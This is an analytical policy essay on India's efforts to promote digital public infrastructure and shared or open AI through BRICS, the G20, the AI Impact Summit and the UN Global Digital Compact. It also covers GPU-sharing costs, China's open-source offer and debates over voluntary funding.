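India could afford to offer 2.5 million GPU hours a year, and doing so would help its argument more than the charter has. The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs, running continuously, produce that many hours in less than three days. Even at 130 rupees an hour, twice the subsidised Indian rate, a year's supply would cost 325 million rupees, or about 0.3% of the Mission's five-year budget. Gitau warned that hardware is wasted on countries without electricity, trained staff or data, and recalled development projects whose computers nobody had switched on three years later. Remote access to chips in India would avoid the electricity problem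 but not the shortage of staff and data.

### BRICS and China's offer

The clearest support for open models came from BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, at a summit India did not host. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, its leaders issued a statement on AI governance that encouraged open-source development and "open foundational models", meaning general models that others can adapt. They argued that openness lets researchers examine, audit and improve AI systems.

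The leaders qualified this support. Open-source development was to be "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government that prefers closed models can accept the statement without changing its policy. The leaders also wanted protection against the unauthorised use of copyrighted work in AI, with fair payment for its owners, which is in tension with releasing training data. On DPI, they agreed only that digital government services based on it "may act as catalysts" for inclusion.

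Modi called the statement "a positive step" and asked for global standards to verify whether digital content is authentic, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. That September, after a meeting India chaired, BRICS foreign ministers recommitted to the statement in a BRICS joint media statement (2025). In 2026, when India chaired BRICS, the group's ministers recommitted to it again, supported stronger DPI and congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

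India's year as BRICS chair involved more than 400 meetings in 30 cities, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026), citing an article by Tuhu Nugraha in Modern Diplomacy, reports that in the declaration of 12 September leaders welcomed work on a BRICS repository of DPI and on pilot projects, and recognised a DPI focus group. The repository repeats an idea from the G20 three years earlier, but the pilots go further because countries would have to test something together.

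Nugraha also notes that India describes its DPI agreements as aimed more at cooperation on architecture and design principles than at exporting finished products. This makes DPI easier for BRICS governments to accept, since each keeps control of its own system. Payments have moved more slowly. Leaders encouraged their payments task force to keep discussing fast, cheap transfers between members, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the declaration, so UPI has not become a BRICS standard.

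The leaders' language on AI was general. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development and credited China's World AI Conference in Shanghai with strengthening international cooperation. Xinhua's summary contains no commitment to open-source AI, but this is weak evidence that leaders retreated from the 2025 statement, because the summary is selective and also leaves out the DPI repository.

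Chinese President Xi Jinping made the most prominent offer of open AI at India's own summit. He said China would lead the creation of open-source AI for BRICS, one of five proposals on trade and technology, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). The plan called for a BRICS open-source AI community, and India had not responded when Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported it.

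The offer is awkward for India. Chinese companies already publish open-weight models stronger than India's, some of which Sarvam rents out, so China could contribute more to the proposed open-source community and would probably lead it. But refusing would look odd from a government that has spent three years asking others to share. India's response to DeepSeek suggests a way to accept. It restricted services that sent data to China but not the downloadable weights, and an open-source community need not involve sending data to China either.

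BRICS parliamentarians meeting in New Delhi in late October backed "equitable access to AI for the Global South", according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). China, Russia and India can all support access without agreeing on whether anyone should publish a model.

### Does it matter that the texts are voluntary?

| Text | Verb | What it applied to |
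|---|---|---|
| G20, September 2023 | Endorse | Recommendations on DPI and financial inclusion |
| G20, September 2023 | Welcome | DPI framework and India's plan for a global repository |
| G20, September 2023 | Take note of | One Future Alliance |
| GPAI, December 2023 | Support India's intention | Projects for equitable access to computing, datasets, algorithms and software |
| GPAI, July 2024 | Share a commitment | An approach relying on "open solutions and common standards" |
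| BRICS, July 2025 | Encourage | Open-source development and open foundational models |
| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Take note of | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and Global AI Impact Commons |
| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | "Can contribute" | Open-source AI applications, "where appropriate" |
| BRICS, September 2026 | Welcome | Work on a BRICS DPI repository and pilot projects |

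None of these agreements is binding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the AI Impact Summit declaration contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. A government could endorse the declaration and share no computing, data or models without breaching it.

India responds that the number of signatures was itself the achievement. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster, describes the result as a "broad-based global consensus". The first reports counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The foreign ministry's final list has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, which refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris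 in 2025, endorsed this one, as did China and Russia. Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye are the only G20 countries missing from the final list. Nigeria, which ranks first in Africa on Gitau's index of demand for computing, is also missing.

Getting the United States and China to endorse the same text on AI took some diplomatic skill. Their endorsement is little evidence that either accepts India's argument, because the text does not require them to do anything. India got broad consensus by leaving out what governments would have argued about. The wording on AI also tends to be weaker in larger groups. Roughly ten BRICS governments encouraged open models, GPAI's 29 members supported India's intention to widen access, and 90 countries took note of a charter.

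Voluntary texts can matter if governments keep building on them. The OECD's Recommendation on AI has no legal force, yet GPAI's members made it the basis of their merged partnership in 2024. BRICS leaders have begun to build on their texts about DPI in the same way, moving from a remark about catalysts in 2025 to a repository and pilot projects in 2026. Support for shared computing has weakened since 2023, when ministers backed India's plan to widen access to a specific list of resources. Cost probably explains the difference, since a country can join a DPI pilot and keep its own system, but somebody has to pay for shared GPU time.

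## India's arguments at the United Nations

India has also argued for DPI and shared AI at the United Nations, which almost every government belongs to. On 22 September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, as part of a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The Compact is non-binding, like the texts India obtained elsewhere, but in it governments "commit" to measures that include open AI models. This wording is stronger than what they accepted in the G20 or at the AI Impact Summit.

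### What governments committed to in the Compact

The Compact covers digital public goods and DPI in one section and AI in another. It includes both commitments and passages that only describe what governments think.

| Subject | What governments agreed | Is it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital public goods | They include open AI models and help societies direct technology to their own needs | No, a shared view |
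| Open AI models | To develop, spread and maintain "safe and secure" ones by 2030, along with open-source software, open data and open standards | Yes |
| Design of DPI | There are "multiple models", and each society will follow its own priorities | No, a shared view |
| Safeguards for DPI | To agree on a set that different countries can use | Yes |
| Experience with DPI | To publish good practice and examples, building on existing repositories | Yes |
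| Money for digital public goods and DPI | To increase investment, especially in developing countries | Yes, but with no amount |
| AI capacity | Partnerships to widen access to open models, open training data and computing | General support |
| Money for AI capacity | The Secretary-General should develop "innovative voluntary financing options" | No, a request for proposals |

The commitment on open AI models goes further than India's own AI guidelines, which make no recommendation about such models. It is also easy to satisfy. Governments are to act "through multi-stakeholder cooperation", so a government that never publishes a model can point to companies and universities that do. The words "safe and secure" let a government withhold a model it thinks could be misused. The Compact does not specify how much of a model must be public, so India could probably count Sarvam 105B, even though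 it fails the Digital Public Goods Standard.

### India's part in the negotiations

India hosted one of the three regional consultations on the Compact, a workshop for about 50 people in New Delhi in March 2023. Abhishek Singh, then head of the IT ministry's e-governance division, told them that India's strategy centred on digital public goods and infrastructure, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Asia Regional Consultation* (2023). He also described a portal for showing India's open-source code to other countries.

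The participants' own proposals were more demanding. They wanted countries to commit in principle to open source, funding to cover the whole life of a DPI project instead of only its launch, and publicly funded research to be open source. But the participants came from companies, charities and universities as well as governments, so their proposals don't show what the Indian government wanted.

India stated its position more clearly at the negotiating session of 29 February 2024, although Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives only an AI-generated summary of the speech. India preferred flexible frameworks to prescriptive policies and warned that too much regulation would hold back innovation. It wanted negotiators to learn from digital successes in developing countries, including its own, and to avoid politicising human rights and internet governance.

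Other governments made more specific requests than India that day. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists the European Union, the Baltic states, South Africa and the United States among those who wanted the Compact to promote DPI. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, also wanted this, and India supported the bloc's statement. The Small States Group and the United Arab Emirates raised open-source AI. The summary does not mention India on either subject.

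By April 2024, the first draft of the Global Digital Compact already had a section on "digital public goods and infrastructure", which Global Partners Digital welcomed in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024). India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, later traced the UN's interest in digital public infrastructure (DPI) to India's G20 presidency. Until 2023, he said in the Permanent Mission of India's *Empowering the Digital Citizen of the Future* (2025), DPI "did not appear in any headline". In September 2023, the G20 accepted a framework for DPI and the UN launched an initiative to bring DPI to 100 countries by 2030. Digital Watch's report on a 2025 panel, *WS #98 Universal Principles Local Realities Multistakeholder Pathways for DPI*, gives much the same history.

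The timing supports India's claim to have made DPI an international subject, but it is much weaker evidence that India shaped the Compact's wording, because other governments, including the United States and South Africa, already supported DPI when drafting began. The commitment to build on "existing" repositories would fit the one India launched through the G20, but the Compact doesn't name it. The record suggests that other governments shaped the wording on open AI models.

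### Sharing DPI and protecting sovereignty

The day after governments adopted the Compact, Modi told the UN's Summit of the Future that India was "ready to share its digital public infrastructure with the entire world". He also asked for global digital governance that upholds "national sovereignty and integrity" (PMO India, 2024), but did not mention AI.

India's offer is vague because it could mean sharing a design, some code or just advice. Harish made it sound more generous than it is when he called India's systems "open-source assets" at an event on DPI in New York in April 2025. Sunbird, the software behind India's national schools platform, is open source, but Aadhaar and UPI are not. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, blurred the same distinction in December 2025 at the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN process that has guided internet policy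 since 2003. According to India Shipping News, he presented India's DPI repository as reflecting the principle that digital public goods can be "an equaliser".

Harish made a better case on cost. He said digital checks had cut the cost of verifying a new bank customer from $23 to 50 cents, and the time to open an account from a couple of days to five minutes. Savings of that size would matter to a government trying to get poor people into the banking system, whether or not it could read the code.

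India's claims about safeguards are less convincing. Sudhakar Dalela, a senior foreign ministry official, said in *Universal DPI Safeguards* (2025) that India had integrated the UN's safeguards into its governance and built systems with privacy, equity and accountability "from the outset". The UN launched its safeguards work in 2023, seven years after the UPI pilot and 13 years after the first Aadhaar numbers, so neither system can have started with the UN's safeguards. Dalela did not name a law, an audit or a regulator that had changed because of them. The company that runs UPI still maintains that citizens have no right to see its documents.

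India's emphasis on sovereignty also affects how dependable the infrastructure is. In the Compact, governments commit to refrain from internet shutdowns. In November 2025, India objected to the "unequivocal condemnation" of shutdowns in a General Assembly resolution on human rights and digital technologies, arguing in its *Explanation of Position* (2025) that the text was not nuanced enough. Even when a government has security reasons for cutting off mobile internet, shops in the area lose most of their UPI payments. A country that has moved everyday buying and selling onto such a system therefore gives its government a way to stop much of that trade.

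### Access to AI at the UN

On AI, India has mostly asked for access to computing, data and skills. At the June 2025 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN gathering of governments, companies and activists, Abhishek Singh described how India subsidised GPUs and asked the public to contribute recordings and text in smaller Indian languages. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* (2025), he wanted to take both ideas abroad and build a global repository of AI applications for health, farming and education.

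Singh also backed a "CERN for AI", an idea Wai Sit Si Thou of the UN's trade and development agency had raised earlier in the session. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pool money for machines none of them would build alone. The comparison implies more than India has asked for in its formal UN statements, because CERN's members must pay a set contribution every year. Singh suggested instead that countries, foundations and international bodies could join in. Thou also recommended open data and open source.

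India has since done some work on a more modest plan, a UN-supported network of AI training and research centres. At a December 2025 briefing, *Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development*, Harish said the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had offered to join. The institute had held the first workshop in November, and participants had produced an outline for a charter. Harish told diplomats that the UN secretariat could not build the network alone and asked their governments to nominate more centres.

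Harish expected to announce "some resource commitments" at the AI Impact Summit two months later. The summit's declaration contained no funding pledges, although individual governments may have made offers outside it. The firmest offer in the briefing was for training. India aimed to provide 10,000 fully funded places across 400 courses at 100 institutions, many of which teach AI, under a programme that has already trained nearly 200,000 foreign officials. Harish gave no similar figure for computing.

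He also said India hosted "nearly 300 open source models", presumably counting everything on AIKosh, whatever its licence.

At the UN's Economic and Social Council in June 2026, Harish argued that a handful of countries and companies should not keep AI's benefits to themselves. He described the record of Aadhaar and UPI, then asked for equitable access to computing, data, finance and skills, according to *ECOSOC Operational Activities for Development Segment* (2026). He did not ask anyone to publish a model, so a company could meet the request by selling cheap access to a closed one.

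### India at the first Global Dialogue

The Compact also led to two new UN bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel, co-chaired by the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings with companies, researchers and campaigners.

India wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to stay within narrow limits. In its *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), it asked for "strict adherence" to the mandate governments had agreed, as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks, and no "policy prescription". Barring policy recommendations can protect the scientists' credibility by keeping them out of political bargaining, but it also makes the panel less likely to tell governments to share computing power or restrict a model.

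The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, said AI governance should rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. He argued that developing countries could not take part properly until governments closed "the glaring capacity gaps that exist today". IANS also reports that he said the Dialogue must take place at the UN, which he described as the leading place for building global consensus.

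The press extracts don't mention open-source AI or DPI. That doesn't show that India has dropped either subject, because the reports quote only parts of the speech and Harish had praised DPI at the UN five weeks earlier. In September 2026 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, again raised unequal access at a meeting of developing countries beside the General Assembly (*AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

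### Voluntary sharing or a duty to pay

The sharpest disagreement at the UN is over whether richer countries should have to share AI. During the Compact negotiations, the Biden administration supported DPI "with appropriate safeguards" but insisted that any technology transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. It also opposed a new UN forum to follow up the Compact. The Trump administration has been more hostile. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration still endorsed India's non-binding summit declaration a few months later.

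China took the other side in 2024. It wanted the Compact to support technology transfer, infrastructure, funding and training for developing countries, and called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March that year, and China sponsored one on help with AI capacity in July. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so India did not have to choose between them.

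The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) concentrates on risk-based rules, scientific evidence and public trust. It contains nothing about open models or digital public goods. This was the EU's full statement, so the omission probably reflects its priorities. It isn't evidence of opposition, because the EU supported digital public goods in the Compact talks. The EU's computing plans focus mostly on Europe, where it wants "a sovereign AI ecosystem".

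The strongest challenge to India's approach comes from the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries that includes India. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the Centre called for a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, and outcomes that are "measurable, financed, and auditable". It also wanted the UN to promote open-source AI so that countries could adapt systems to local languages without depending on one supplier.

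India shares the South Centre's complaint about concentration, but its position on obligations is closer to that of the United States. It has asked for access, offered to share its experience and called the Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing "a strong framework". India did not endorse a compulsory contribution in any of these statements.

The evidence so far supports the South Centre's position on money. Voluntary cooperation has produced useful training places, workshops and a draft charter, which one country can pay for by itself, but it hasn't produced a shared supply of computing. But mandatory technology transfer looks unrealistic, because private companies own most of the technology and the United States would refuse. A fund with stated contributions would be easier to agree on, and India would have more influence over its design if it contributed the first GPU hours.

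Releasing AI models openly doesn't remove the need for funding. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, a critique of the Compact's fourth draft, gives the example of a Meta translation model with published weights that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. Local groups such as Lesan and Ghana NLP did better in several of those languages, yet investors moved away from local companies after Meta's announcement. This example shows that a free model from a rich company can hurt the local developers whom openness should help, though not how often this happens. The critique argues for public funding of AI models and computing, partly because the Compact relied so heavily on private investors.

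Few governments have asked for openness by default. Lesotho came close in 2024 when it supported sharing digital technology unconditionally, especially to address climate change. The South Centre wants open-source AI, but it also wants developing countries to treat training data as "a sovereign resource" and control who uses it. Those aims conflict if a model counts as fully open only when its data is public. India handles openness case by case, as AIKosh's permission system shows, and it would be more persuasive if its diplomats said so.

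Both India and China praise the UN but do much of their practical work elsewhere. India's most specific recent agreement on DPI, for pilot projects, came through BRICS, where Xi Jinping also made his offer of open-source AI. Smaller groups can move faster, and a host or chair has more control over the agenda. But most of the poorest countries aren't members, and they are the least able to buy what the UN doesn't provide.

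Kirti Vardhan Singh called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but it cannot bind governments. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Governments are due to review the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They have until 2030 to meet its commitment on open models.
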